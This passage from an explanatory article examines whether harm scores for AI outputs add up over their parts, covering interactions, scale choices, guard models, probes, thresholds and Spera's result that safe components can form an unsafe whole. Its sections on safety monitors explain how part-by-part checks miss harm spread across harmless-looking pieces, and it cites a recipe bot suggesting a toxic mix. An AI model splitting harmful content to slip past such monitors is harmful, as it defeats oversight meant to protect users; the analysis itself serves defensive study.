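# Can the harmfulness of model outputs be divided into additive contributions of their parts?

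## Parts, harm scores and what additive means

A score is additive when the value of a whole equals a starting value plus a separate contribution from each part. Companies screen the inputs and outputs of their language models with automatic classifiers. These classifiers, and the methods for explaining them, often score each word, message or image separately and then combine the scores. Correct harm scores for the pieces are certain to add up to a correct score for the whole only if harm is additive.

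For example, advice to clean a floor with bleach or with an ammonia product is ordinary, but advice to mix the two is dangerous. The Georgia Department of Public Health warns in *Dangerous Household Cleaning Combinations* that products which are safe alone can be dangerous together, and that bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas, chloramine. The Washington State Department of Health, in *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners*, lists symptoms from coughing to fluid in the lungs.

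At least one AI product has made this mistake. In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket Pak'nSave launched a "Savey Meal-bot" that composed recipes from whatever ingredients its users entered. A political commentator, Liam Hehir, entered water, bleach and ammonia and got an "aromatic water mix", the NZ Herald reported. (The AI Incident Database's *Incident 594* speaks of chlorine gas. By the health departments' account, chlorine comes from bleach and acids.)

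Some vocabulary makes the example exact. A *part* is any piece into which someone divides the material under judgement. Let part A be the bleach tip and part B the ammonia tip. A *harm function* v gives a harm score v(S) to every subset S of the parts, including the empty one, ∅. The score v(∅) is the *baseline*. The *main effect* of a part is the change it makes by itself, so for the bleach tip it is v(A) − v(∅). The harm function is *additive* when, for every subset S,

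v(S) = v(∅) + the sum of the main effects of the parts in S.

The *interaction* is whatever remains of the joint score after the baseline and the main effects come out. For two parts it simplifies to

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅).

Suppose no advice scores 0, either tip alone scores 1, and the two together score 10 because a reader who follows both on the same floor mixes the products. The additive model predicts 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The interaction is 10 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 8, which is most of the harm. An interaction can also be negative. If two messages reveal the same dangerous fact and each scores 6 alone, they may still score 6 together, and the interaction is then −6. Whether harm is additive can also depend on the scale of v, for example on whether v is a probability or its logarithm.

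*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) arranges the same four evaluations differently. The standalone effect of the bleach tip is 1. Its in-context effect, the difference it makes once the ammonia tip is there, is 10 − 1 = 9. The gap between the two is again 8. Both 1 and 9 are defensible answers to how harmful the bleach tip is. Textbooks on experiments often use "main effect" for the average of the two, which is 5 here and includes half of the interaction.

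Additivity is attractive because an additive harm function takes few numbers to specify. A conversation of 20 messages has 1,048,576 subsets, each of which could in principle have its own harm score, but an additive function determines all of these scores from 21 numbers, one for each message and one for the empty subset.

### What the answer depends on

Whether a harm function is additive depends first on how the output is divided into parts. If both cleaning tips are in one message and the whole message counts as one part, that part has a main effect of 10 and the interaction between the tips is hidden. Any harm function is additive over a single part. Finer divisions reveal interactions. In the Georgia leaflet, for example, the word "never" makes a text containing "mix", "bleach" and "ammonia" a safety notice.

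Researchers define the parts very differently. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers, has separate labels for the user's request, the model's reasoning and its final answer. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) treats the image and the text as the parts, and changes one while holding the other fixed until a safe combination becomes an unsafe one. *ADR* (2026), a detection system for AI agents inside companies, uses a coarser unit and raises alerts on whole sessions.

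In *SEAM* (2026), a test for agents that operate a computer, the parts are the user's instruction and the screens that the agent sees. Its tasks meet the formal condition that a careful human reader would find the instruction and each screen harmless on its own, yet carrying out the task harms the person it is for. The agent has to connect a fact about the person, a fact about an object and the link between them, and no page contains more than one of these. With a score of 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the baseline and all main effects are 0 and the whole task scores 1, so all of the harm is interaction.

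The choice of v matters just as much. A score for offensive language and a score for dangerous help can rank the same answers in opposite order, since a reply can be polite and still give detailed instructions for a crime, as *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out. That paper measures harm with OpenAI's moderation service, which returns a score between 0 and 1 in each of 13 categories, and uses the highest. If one passage scores 0.5 for harassment and another 0.5 for violence, the pair still scores 0.5, although the additive model predicts 1. The scoring rule alone produces this interaction of −0.5. *FUSE* (2026) instead gives up to 25 points for each of four qualities of a harmful answer, such as completeness and how easily a reader could carry it out, and combines them into one severity score. Even if a rubric adds up points for separate qualities, there can still be an interaction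 between two passages.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) measure what a person can do with a model beyond what search engines and other conventional tools already allow. They divide people's performance with AI by their performance without it. A ratio of 1 means no added capability, and they treat an infinite ratio, where people without AI could do nothing, as a separate warning sign. By this measure, the fact about bleach and ammonia adds almost nothing to what a malicious reader can do, because it is available on a health department's website.

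The danger to a careless reader is real, and its size depends on what that reader knows. *Knowledge and Practices Regarding Safe Household Cleaning and Disinfection for COVID-19 Prevention* (Gharpure, Hunter and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 502 US adults from an opt-in internet panel. Only 58% knew not to mix bleach with ammonia, and only 35% knew not to mix it with vinegar. For someone who knows the rule and keeps the products apart, the four scores might be 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the two tips would not interact.

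The scores also depend on what takes the place of an absent part. The scores of 0, 1, 1 and 10 assume that a reader without the ammonia tip has no ammonia around. The Washington department notes that glass cleaners, paints and cat litter boxes can all contain ammonia. For a reader about to clean a litter box, the score is already 1 with neither tip, the bleach tip alone raises it to 10, and the ammonia tip changes nothing. The interaction is then 10 − 10 − 1 + 1 = 0, and the bleach tip has a main effect of 9.

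Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the same point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. If the reference point is (0, 0), each input gets half of the credit. If it is (1, 0), the second input gets all of it, even though the function and its output are the same. They list the usual substitutes for a missing input: zeros, the average of the data, a random sample from the data, or something closer to the original, such as a paraphrase. For text, each of these has drawbacks. Deleting a word, for example, can leave a sentence that nobody would write, and the classifier's score for it may be a poor guide to how it treats normal sentences.

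### Guard models, probes and thresholds

A *guard model* is a language model trained to label text or images as safe or unsafe. It checks a user's request or a model's answer against a safety policy, either before or after the main model writes anything (*GLiGuard*, 2026). The guard models in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) have a third label, "controversial", for material whose safety depends on context or on whose policy applies. One version labels a complete text, while another gives a label after each token (a word or word fragment), so an unsafe answer can be stopped early.

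A *probe* is a much smaller classifier that reads a model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes internally for every token, instead of the text. In the simplest design, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the probe multiplies each token's activations by fixed weights, adds up the products, and averages over all tokens. A probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, puts the extra computation per token at effectively zero. Google DeepMind now runs probes of this general family in its Gemini models. A probe may pick up combinations of parts even though its average over tokens looks like an additive score, because each token's activations already reflect the text before it.

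Probes and many guard models produce a number, and the system acts when that number is above a *threshold*. With a threshold of 5, the two cleaning tips pass individually, and so does their sum of 2. A classifier stops them only if it reads them together and scores them 10. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two rules for choosing the threshold. The first picks the value that best balances catching harmful cases with passing harmless ones. The second picks the lowest score among all known harmful cases, which guarantees catching all of them but usually causes more false alarms.

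The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that a classifier flags. Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more harm but also raises this rate, so a catch rate means little unless the false-positive rate is given too. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) therefore sets seven monitors, including four guard models and two probes, to flag exactly 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. The monitors then caught between 72% and 94% of 647 plainly worded harmful requests. The false-positive rate also depends on the choice of harmless cases. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), also from Anthropic, reports 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set.

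People often confuse the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that raise an alert, with the share of alerts that are false. In the deployment that *ADR* covers, analysts judged 49% of alerts to be false positives. The system's false-positive rate could still be tiny, because the 49% leaves out harmless sessions that raised no alert. The two numbers can differ greatly when harm is rare. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate, run on a million harmless messages and a thousand harmful ones, raises 10,000 false alarms and at most 1,000 true ones.

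### Where everyday practice assumes additivity

Scoring messages one at a time works only if no message changes what another one means. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) offers some support for the practice. In conversations about mental health, a language model scored each chatbot reply together with the user message just before it, and the average of these scores closely tracked the score for the whole conversation. This suggests that scores are nearly additive for this rubric and this kind of conversation. The paper acknowledges that such scores cannot capture how earlier context alters a later exchange. Close overall agreement could hide the few conversations where this happens.

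Summing or averaging the parts' scores assumes that harm is additive. The two cleaning tips score 1 each, so their average is also 1, and no threshold on the average can block the pair while allowing either tip alone. A threshold low enough to block their sum of 2 would also block any other two tips that score 1 each.

Lists of the "most harmful words" rest on the same idea. Many come from SHAP, which uses Shapley values, an averaging rule from game theory, to divide a classifier's score among the words. In *An Explainable System for Offensive Content Detection in Nastaliq Urdu* (2026), the list for one comment gives 0.47 to the word for "big" and 0.51 to the word for "is". The authors suspect that the classifier has partly learned how offensive comments tend to be phrased. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) finds that SHAP sensibly picks out insults in toxic comments. It also finds that when the classifier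 wrongly flags a harmless comment, SHAP sometimes points to a single swear word or political term that is innocuous in context.

The classifiers may also rely on single words. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged replies that used the same words as hate speech to argue against it, and missed hate speech in coded language.

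A single number per feature can conceal how the feature acts. Oh found that in eight real datasets, 45 to 57% of the pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values acted in different ways, for instance one on its own and the other only in combination. The datasets were tables, so the share could well be different for words in a text.

### Harm, classifier and explanation

There are three questions about additivity: whether harm itself is additive, whether a given classifier is additive, and whether an additive explanation describes that classifier faithfully. Answering one does not settle the others.

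Whether harm is additive depends on the material and the chosen v, and the tasks in *SEAM* show that it is not additive for some material. A classifier's additivity is a separate question, and anyone who can query the classifier can test this for two parts by scoring them together, each alone, and with neither present. Some classifiers are additive by design. A neural additive model, for example, gives each input its own small network and sums the outputs. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports that versions with interactions are significantly more accurate. A strictly additive classifier that takes the two cleaning tips as separate inputs cannot reproduce the scores 0, 1, 1 and 10, however much data it is trained on.

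The faithfulness of an explanation is harder to judge from outside. As Sarpong and Commey explain, an additive explanation consists of an offset plus one contribution for each part that is present, and most methods require the contributions to add up to the difference between the full score and the baseline. An explanation can meet that requirement for any classifier, additive or not. Suppose a classifier does score the cleaning tips correctly, and an explanation assigns 5 to each tip. The contributions add up to the correct total of 10, but they imply that the bleach tip alone would score 5, when the classifier gives it 1.

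## Small harms that add up and harms that exist only in combination

Parts that are harmless on their own can form a harmful whole in three ways. Each part may carry a little harm that stays below a threshold until enough parts are combined. The parts may interact on the scale used to measure harm, such as probability, but add up on another scale. Or they may interact on every scale that preserves the order from less to more harmful. A running total is enough to detect the first kind of harm, but detecting the last kind requires evaluating the parts together.

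### Accumulation

Suppose the baseline is 0, each of eight messages has a main effect of 0.15, and a system acts on any score above 1. Six messages total 0.90 and pass, but seven total 1.05 and all eight total 1.20, which are both over the threshold. This harm function is additive by construction and has no interactions, so checking one message at a time fails only because it doesn't add up the scores.

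This is *accumulation*, in which small main effects add up to more than a threshold without any interaction. As with two parts, the test is to score the empty set, each part alone and the whole, which takes ten scores for eight parts. A match with the additive prediction is good evidence that the parts don't interact, but not proof, because a positive interaction between two messages can cancel a negative one between two others. Scoring the 28 pairs as well would expose such a cancellation.

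The test needs graded scores. If the harm function records only the verdict, 1 above the threshold and 0 otherwise, each of the eight messages scores 0 and the whole scores 1. All of the harm then appears to come from interaction, as it did for the computer tasks in *SEAM*. Verdicts on intermediate subsets still give some evidence that small harms are adding up, because any seven messages cross the threshold and no six do. With only two parts there are no intermediate subsets, so parts that score 0.6 each against a threshold of 1 produce the same four verdicts as a harm that exists only in combination.

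Lowering the threshold for single messages below 0.15 would catch all eight, but it would also flag every other message with that score, most of which will never occur alongside six others.

### Chemicals below their detectable effects

Toxicologists have tested accumulation in the laboratory. In *Something from "nothing"*, Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) combined eight chemicals that weakly imitate estrogen, including bisphenol A, genistein and several parabens and benzophenones. They mixed the chemicals in proportion to their potency so that none would dominate the result, and measured the response with yeast cells genetically modified to react to estrogen.

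Each chemical was present below both its *no observed effect concentration* and its *EC01*. The first is the highest tested concentration at which researchers cannot tell the response from that of untreated cells. The second is the concentration that produces 1% of the maximum effect. Kortenkamp's lecture in *Endocrine Disruption*, published in Japanese, gives the dose as half of the EC01, which is too little for any one chemical to have a measurable effect. The mixture nevertheless had a substantial effect.

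The researchers compared several ways of predicting that effect from the single chemicals:

- *Effect summation* adds the chemicals' separate effects.
- *Independent action* treats the chemicals as independent causes and multiplies their chances of having no effect.
- *Concentration addition* adds the doses, after adjusting each for potency, and then reads the effect of the total dose from the dose-response curve.

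Concentration addition and a common simplification of it that uses fixed potency factors both agreed very well with the experiment. Effect summation and independent action clearly underestimated the response.

Doses can add when effects do not, as a calculation with a curve invented for this example shows. If the effect of dose d is d²/(1 + d²), as a share of the maximum, then half of the EC01 has an effect of 0.25%. Eight such effects sum to 2%, but the eight doses added together have an effect of 14%. With the shallower curve d/(1 + d), adding the effects gives 4.0% and adding the doses gives 3.9%. According to Kortenkamp, the steepness of the real curves lay between these two.

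The chemicals therefore add up on the dose scale but interact on the effect scale. Kortenkamp points out that a researcher who summed their effects would have wrongly reported a synergy. Under independent action, small effects can also combine into a large one. A hundred components that each cause 1% of the maximum effect together cause 63% of it, and at 0.1% each they cause 9.5%. By the same formula, if each of a hundred independent requests has a 1% chance of leading to harm, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

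The finding has held up outside yeast. *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture* reports a joint effect of more than 50% in live fish exposed to chemicals at concentrations that had no effect individually. Evans, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2012) tested mixtures of up to 17 chemicals in *Additive Mixture Effects of Estrogenic Chemicals in Human Cell-Based Assays*. They describe concentration addition as generally a good predictor, although some studies had found small deviations, and chemicals with different effect profiles can influence the result.

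All of these chemicals act on the same biological target, so it makes sense to convert their doses into a common unit. The harms of messages can rarely be converted this way. For example, two messages that reveal the same dangerous fact do not do twice the harm of one.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Suppose a reader may receive two pieces of advice, A and B. The probability that the reader gets hurt is 0.01 with neither, 0.09 with either one alone and 0.49 with both. Each piece alone adds 0.08, so if their effects on the probability were additive, it would be 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.17 with both. The actual probability is 0.32 higher because A and B interact.

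The same numbers can also be written as *odds*, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. The odds are 0.0101 with neither piece of advice, 0.0989 with one and 0.961 with both. One piece multiplies the odds by 9.8. Doing this twice gives odds of 0.968, or a probability of 0.492. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions. One piece raises the log-odds by 2.28, from −4.60 to −2.31, so additivity predicts −0.03 for both. The actual value is −0.04, so there is almost no interaction on this scale.

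Other scales give other answers for the same four probabilities:

| Scale on which the two pieces of advice add up | Predicted probability of harm with both | Compared with the actual 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0.17 | far too low |
| Logarithm of the probability of no harm (independent action) | 0.16 | far too low |
| Log-odds | 0.49 | almost exact |
| Logarithm of the probability of harm | 0.81 | far too high |

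So anyone who reports an interaction has to name the scale. Geneticists also have to choose a scale when they look for *epistasis*, or interaction between genes. In *A complete classification of epistatic two-locus models*, Hallgrímsdóttir and Yuster (2008) note that one common test measures additivity in the log-odds of disease and another in the logarithm of its probability. They add that rejecting an additive model does not show what type of interaction is present.

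The standard warning in psychology comes from Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*. Loftus imagined a memory experiment in which recall drops more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. The experiment measures the probability of a correct answer, but the psychologist wants to know about the quality of the stored information, so the larger drop doesn't establish that people forget faster in that condition. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the two quantities. The difference in forgetting remains under two of them, disappears under another, and reverses under the last.

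An interaction is *removable* if some increasing change of scale makes the scores additive. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an example they credit to Loftus. On a 100 km trip, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Both increases are 10 km/h, so the starting speed matters when the change is measured in hours per kilometre but not in kilometres per hour.

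They also found that researchers seldom take this into account. Of 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, only four were clearly ones that no change of scale removes. When they showed graphs of invented results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, four recognised that the interaction was removable.

For two parts, the order of the four scores determines whether an increasing change of scale can remove an interaction. It can do so exactly when each part moves the score in the same direction (up, down or not at all) whether or not the other part is present. In an additive function, the direction of a part's effect never depends on the other part, and an increasing change of scale preserves directions, so it cannot remove an interaction in which they differ. When the directions agree, a change of scale can stretch or shrink the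 gaps between scores until each part changes the score by the same amount with or without the other.

By this test, even the interaction between the bleach tip and the ammonia tip is removable. Their scores were 0, 1, 1 and 10, and a new scale that keeps 0 and 1 but turns 10 into 2 makes them additive. The chemicals still react, whichever scale is used. The test is weak when there are only two parts, because almost any "worse together" pattern passes it.

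Removing an interaction by changing the scale doesn't reduce the harm either. In the earlier example, 490 of every 1,000 people who read both pieces of advice get hurt, while a planner who added probabilities would have prepared for 170. The log-odds scale helps with prediction, because a classifier that adds log-odds, such as logistic regression, can correctly predict the 490 from the effects of each piece alone.

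*Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists bounded scales and yes-or-no outcomes among the situations where scaling decisions make interactions appear or disappear. If a harm score runs from 0 to 1 with a baseline of 0, two passages that each score 0.7 have a negative interaction whatever they contain, because the pair cannot reach their sum of 1.4.

Extra measurements can sometimes identify the right scale. Birnbaum (1974) asked raters to judge hypothetical people described by two adjectives, and the ratings showed interactions that a change of scale could have removed. Birnbaum then asked raters to judge how much two of these hypothetical people differed in likableness. The order of those judgments was inconsistent with any additive model, so Birnbaum concluded that the interactions were real. Evaluators of harm could use the same method by asking raters which of two additions worsens a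 text more.

### One curve for all the parts

The claim that a change of scale removes the interactions is much stronger when there are many parts, because a single change has to work for every combination. Geneticists call the case where one does *global epistasis*. Mutations add up in a hidden trait, and all of the apparent interaction arises because an organism's fitness depends nonlinearly on that trait.

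*Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* illustrates this with two curves. If fitness is exp(λ), where λ is the hidden trait, beneficial mutations have increasing returns. A mutation that raises λ by 1 takes fitness from 1 to 2.7 when λ starts at 0, and from 2.7 to 7.4 when it starts at 1. With the curve 1 − exp(−λ), the same mutation adds 0.63 when λ starts at 0 and 0.23 when it starts at 1. The second curve is also the formula for independent action in toxicology, so mixtures of independent causes are a special case of the same idea.

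Global epistasis, in which harm depends on a hidden additive trait through a strictly increasing curve, can be tested without knowing the curve's shape. Under this hypothesis, two contexts with the same harm score have the same hidden total, so adding the same part to both must produce the same new score. A single pair whose new scores clearly differ rules out every such curve.

In the cleaning example, the bleach tip and the ammonia tip each score 1. Adding another ammonia tip for the same floor raises the score to 10 in the bleach case, but only to perhaps 2 in the ammonia case. The starting scores and the added tip are the same, but the results differ by about 8 because the harm depends on which product the reader already has on the floor, and a single total doesn't include that information.

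In real data, the two sources of interaction often occur together. *MoCHI* describes software that estimates a general curve and specific pairwise interactions at the same time. One test uses 3,072 variants of a piece of a human gene, covering all combinations of 12 mutations, and the paper reports that the method separates the two sources without prior hypotheses. *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* (2025) estimates the curve in a set of genetic data and removes its effect. Interactions remain, and a purely additive approximation of the underlying traits does not capture all of the mutations' effects.

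If harm scores behave similarly, a better scale will explain some of the interaction between messages, but not all of it. How much remains has to be measured, and the check with equal-scoring contexts is an easy first step.

### When both parts must be present

The simplest specific interaction is the *AND pattern*, in which harm occurs only when certain parts are all present. With two parts, the score might be 0 with neither part, 0 with either part alone, and 10 with both. No strictly increasing change of scale makes these scores additive. The three equal scores stay equal, so each part's effect on its own is still 0 and the additive prediction for the pair is still the baseline, while the pair's actual score is higher.

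A summed score with a threshold can still produce the right verdicts. If each part scores 1 point and the threshold is 1.5, the pair is flagged but neither part is flagged alone. This does not contradict the previous paragraph, because a threshold discards the differences between totals on the same side of it. Here, an output with neither part scores 0 and an output with one part scores 1, but both are labelled "harmless".

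For this reason Wagenmakers and colleagues class such patterns separately, as "borderline nonremovable". In graphs of these patterns, the lines for the two conditions touch without crossing. It is hard to establish from data that the lines really touch, because that requires showing that an effect is exactly zero. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) shows how a crude measure can make them appear to touch. If the measure does not register small differences near the bottom of its range, two purely additive effects look like an AND pattern. A harm classifier that gives 0.00 to every mild text would produce the same false pattern. Anyone who wants to conclude that two parts are harmless except in combination should first check whether the score can detect small harms.

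The points in a summed score also need not measure harm. In the example, each part gets 1 point although it does no harm by itself. A classifier trained on whole texts can learn such points from what a part tends to appear with. A system that scored each part by the harm it does alone and added the scores would compute 0 + 0 and fail to flag the pair.

### Crossed patterns

Some patterns of harm can't be reproduced by adding up points for each part, whatever the points are. In a *crossed pattern*, two pairs are harmful, but swapping partners between them makes two harmless pairs. Let A be the bleach tip, B the ammonia tip, C a second bleach tip and D a second ammonia tip, all for the same floor. AB and CD are harmful because each combines bleach with ammonia, but AC and BD are harmless because each involves only one product.

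The following proof, worked here from the definitions, takes four lines. Suppose that an additive score gives the tips a, b, c and d points and flags any pair whose total is above a threshold t. To judge all four pairs correctly it must satisfy

a + b > t and c + d > t,

a + c ≤ t and b + d ≤ t.

Adding the two inequalities in the upper line gives a + b + c + d > 2t, and adding the two in the lower line gives a + b + c + d ≤ 2t. These contradict each other, so no such score exists.

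Using a baseline other than 0 does not help, because it changes all four totals equally and so only shifts the threshold t. Averaging instead of summing does not help either, because every pair has two parts and each total is simply halved. Applying an increasing function to the totals moves the threshold with them, so each pair stays on the same side of it. The interaction in a crossed pattern is therefore non-removable.

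The proof can also be used as a test. If swapping one part between two harmful pairs produces two harmless pairs, no additive score fits. Unlike the test for accumulation, this one requires only verdicts on whole pairs, with no scores for individual parts. Researchers use a related design for memes, replacing the image or the text so that the verdict changes.

Crossed patterns also arise within a sentence. "Never mix bleach and ammonia" and "always keep bleach and ammonia apart" are good advice, but swapping "never" and "always" makes both dangerous. Whether each word makes the sentence safe or harmful depends on the rest of the sentence, so neither can be given a fixed harm score. Geneticists call the equivalent *sign epistasis*, which *Sign Epistasis and the Geometry of Interactions* (2018) defines as a mutation raising fitness against one genetic background and lowering it against another.

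The proof covers only increasing changes of scale, and *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) explains why that restriction matters. An increasing curve preserves the order of the hidden trait, so it can change the size of a mutation's effect but not its direction. A curve that rises and then falls can change the direction too. If "always" and "keep apart" get 0 points each, and "never" and "mix" get 1 each, the two dangerous sentences total 1, while the safe ones total 0 and 2. A rule that flags a total of exactly 1 classifies all four sentences correctly. But the total is no longer a harm score in any ordinary sense, because the sentence with the most points, "never mix", is a safety warning.

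### What a summed score costs

An additive score can flag combined harms, but it cannot separate a harmful combination from a harmless one with the same total. This limitation need not cause errors when only one pair is harmful. If each part of that pair gets 1 point, every other part gets 0 and the threshold is 1.5, the score flags that pair and no other.

An additive score can't classify every pair correctly when AB and CD are harmful but AC and BD are harmless. If AB and CD both score above the threshold t, the scores of the four parts sum to more than 2t, so at least one of AC and BD must also score above t. Any threshold therefore either flags at least one harmless pair or misses at least one harmful pair.

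The same argument extends to larger collections. Suppose ten harmful pairs have no part in common, and the other 180 possible pairings of their twenty parts are harmless. Any two harmful pairs, AB and CD, can be rearranged into AC and BD or into AD and BC. Each rearrangement has the same total score as the original two pairs, so a summed score that flags both AB and CD also flags at least one pair in each rearrangement, or at least two of the four harmless pairings. Each of the 180 harmless pairings belongs to exactly one such group of four, so a summed score that flags all ten harmful pairs also flags at least 90 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of at least 50%. A summed score that raises no false alarms can flag at most one of the ten harmful pairs.

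These limits hold for a given division into parts, and a different division can sometimes avoid them. In the cleaning example, the two parts could be "the text recommends bleach" and "the text recommends ammonia", however many tips it contains. Two bleach tips then score 1 point instead of 2, and a bleach tip with an ammonia tip scores 2. This turns the crossed pattern into an AND pattern, and a threshold of 1.5 classifies all four pairs correctly. But choosing this division requires knowing in advance that the product is what matters about a tip. The presence of a product is also a fact about the whole text, which no sum over separately scored tips can supply.

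## Why checking each part cannot guarantee a safe whole

Many safety checks do not add up scores at all. They pass or block each part separately, and the whole goes through if every part passes. The argument against relying on such a check has three premises:

- Some harms need several parts together.
- The checker judges each part without seeing the others.
- Each of these parts is also common in harmless use.

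A checker that judges each part separately can stop a harmful pair only by blocking at least one of its two parts. It then blocks that part in harmless uses too.

Suppose the bleach tip and the ammonia tip each appear in 10,000 conversations, and 20 conversations contain both. A checker that always blocks the bleach tip stops all 20 harmful conversations and 9,980 harmless ones, or 499 harmless ones for each harmful one. Blocking at random doesn't improve this ratio. If the checker blocks only the bleach tip, 90% of the time, it stops an average of 18 harmful conversations and 8,982 harmless ones, which is the same ratio. If it blocks each tip independently about 68% of the time, it also stops an average of 18 harmful conversations, but about 13,600 harmless ones. A summed score with a suitable threshold would flag only the 20 harmful conversations.

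A summed score does better than a part-by-part checker even where it also makes errors. In the earlier example, twenty parts form ten harmful pairs and 180 harmless ones. A part-by-part checker has to block one part from each harmful pair. The ten remaining parts form 45 harmless pairs, so the checker blocks the other 135 harmless pairs, or 75%. The best summed score blocks 90, or 50%.

The argument's first premise is true of the cleaning tips because of chemistry, and true of the computer tasks in *SEAM* by design. The premise about the checker holds for a filter that reads single messages and for a company that approves software components one at a time. It fails for a classifier that reads a whole conversation, unless the parts are in separate conversations.

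The premise about harmless use is probably the easiest to get around. If one of the required parts has hardly any harmless use, blocking that part alone stops the harm and blocks little else. For example, if a dangerous recipe needs two household products and a substance that no household keeps, a checker can ignore the products and block advice about the substance. The argument is strongest when every part has common harmless uses.

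### Spera's theorem

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves a version of this argument for systems assembled from components, such as AI agents with tools. The parts are *capabilities*, such as searching for flights or reading a customer's profile. Each rule makes the capabilities in a set T available when every capability in a set S is present. A network of such rules is a *directed hypergraph*. An arrow in an ordinary graph starts from a single node, so it cannot represent a rule that requires several capabilities together.

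The *closure* of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything the system can eventually do if it starts with A. To compute it, one applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the resulting capabilities to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. Spera's example is a travel agent that starts able to interpret a request and read the user's profile. The first round adds flight search, hotel search and visa checks. The profile and the two searches together then allow price comparison, and the price and the visa check together allow a flight booking. After five rounds the agent has all 12 capabilities, including a discounted package that requires a flight, a hotel and insurance.

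Some capabilities are *forbidden*. A set A is safe if cl(A) contains no forbidden capability. The theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, and three capabilities are enough to prove it. Let f be forbidden, and let the only rule be that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

This is the AND pattern.

Components that are safe separately can form an unsafe whole only if some rule has at least two conditions. If every rule has only one, anything the combined system can reach is at the end of a chain that starts from a single capability. The component with that capability could reach the end of the chain on its own, so approving each component separately does guarantee a safe whole.

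Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. Logicians already knew that rules with several conditions behave this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless privileges into dangerous ones. The contribution Spera claims is applying the result to AI agents. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so the author has a commercial interest in showing that component checks are insufficient.

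The theorem rules out certifying a system by certifying its components, but the whole system can still be certified if the rules are known. One can compute the closure of the combined set, in time proportional to the size of the hypergraph, and check whether it contains anything forbidden. Engineers may be able to write down the rules for software tools, but nobody has a complete list of which facts in text combine into which harms.

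### Minimal unsafe sets

An unsafe set is *minimal* if removing any one of its members makes it safe. In the three-capability example, the minimal unsafe sets are {u₁, u₂} and {f}. Spera shows that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. An operator could therefore list these sets once and check every new group against the list.

The list of minimal unsafe sets can be very long. Suppose f needs 20 intermediate capabilities, and each of them can be supplied by either of two further capabilities of its own. This system has only 61 capabilities and 41 rules. To reach f, a group needs each intermediate capability or one of its two suppliers, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, minimal unsafe sets. Computing the closure of one group takes at most 41 rule applications, so checking a single group is much easier without the list.

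Spera also states that deciding whether a given set B is a minimal unsafe set is *coNP-complete*, which would mean that nobody knows a fast general method for it. The claim cannot be right unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, because the definition provides a fast test. The test computes the closure of B to confirm that B is unsafe, then confirms that removing any single member leaves a safe set. If B has n members, this takes n + 1 closures, and Spera's own algorithm computes each one quickly.

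The proof appeals to a 1995 paper by Eiter and Gottlob on *hitting sets*, which are sets that contain at least one member of every set in a collection. Their later survey, *Hypergraph Transversal Computation and Related Problems in Logic and AI*, discusses the difficult problem of deciding whether a list of minimal hitting sets is complete. Deciding whether one set belongs on the list is a different, easier problem. The survey calls even the completeness problem "most likely not co-NP-complete", because a known algorithm solves it in only slightly more than polynomial time. *New Results on Monotone Dualization and Generating Hypergraph Transversals* (Eiter, Gottlob and Makino, 2002) describes its exact difficulty as a prominent open problem.

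A part-by-part checker has to block at least one member of every minimal unsafe set. A list of parts that does this is called a hitting set. In the example with 3.5 billion minimal unsafe sets, blocking four capabilities is enough: f itself and all three options for any one of the 20 places. This also blocks harmless uses of those three options, so the best place to choose is the one whose options people use least often for harmless purposes.

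Another of Spera's theorems, on diminishing returns, fails on the paper's own example. It states that a new capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. But in the example, adding u₂ to the empty set gives one new capability (u₂), while adding it to {u₁} gives two (u₂ and f). The paper's guarantee for choosing new capabilities one at a time depends on this theorem. Neither error affects the result that two safe sets can have an unsafe union.

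A second paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows that the framework is equivalent to the simplest form of Datalog, a rule language from database research. An example of a Datalog rule is "if bleach and ammonia are present, then chloramine is present." In Datalog terms, the closure of A is the set of all facts that follow from A, and a minimal unsafe set is a set of facts from which something forbidden follows, but only if every fact in the set is included.

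Because of the equivalence, existing database methods can be used here. When someone adds a tool, these methods can update the earlier results instead of recomputing everything. They also record how each fact was derived, so an auditor can see which capabilities led to a forbidden one. The second paper repeats the claim about coNP-completeness.

### Joint dependencies in ordinary tool use

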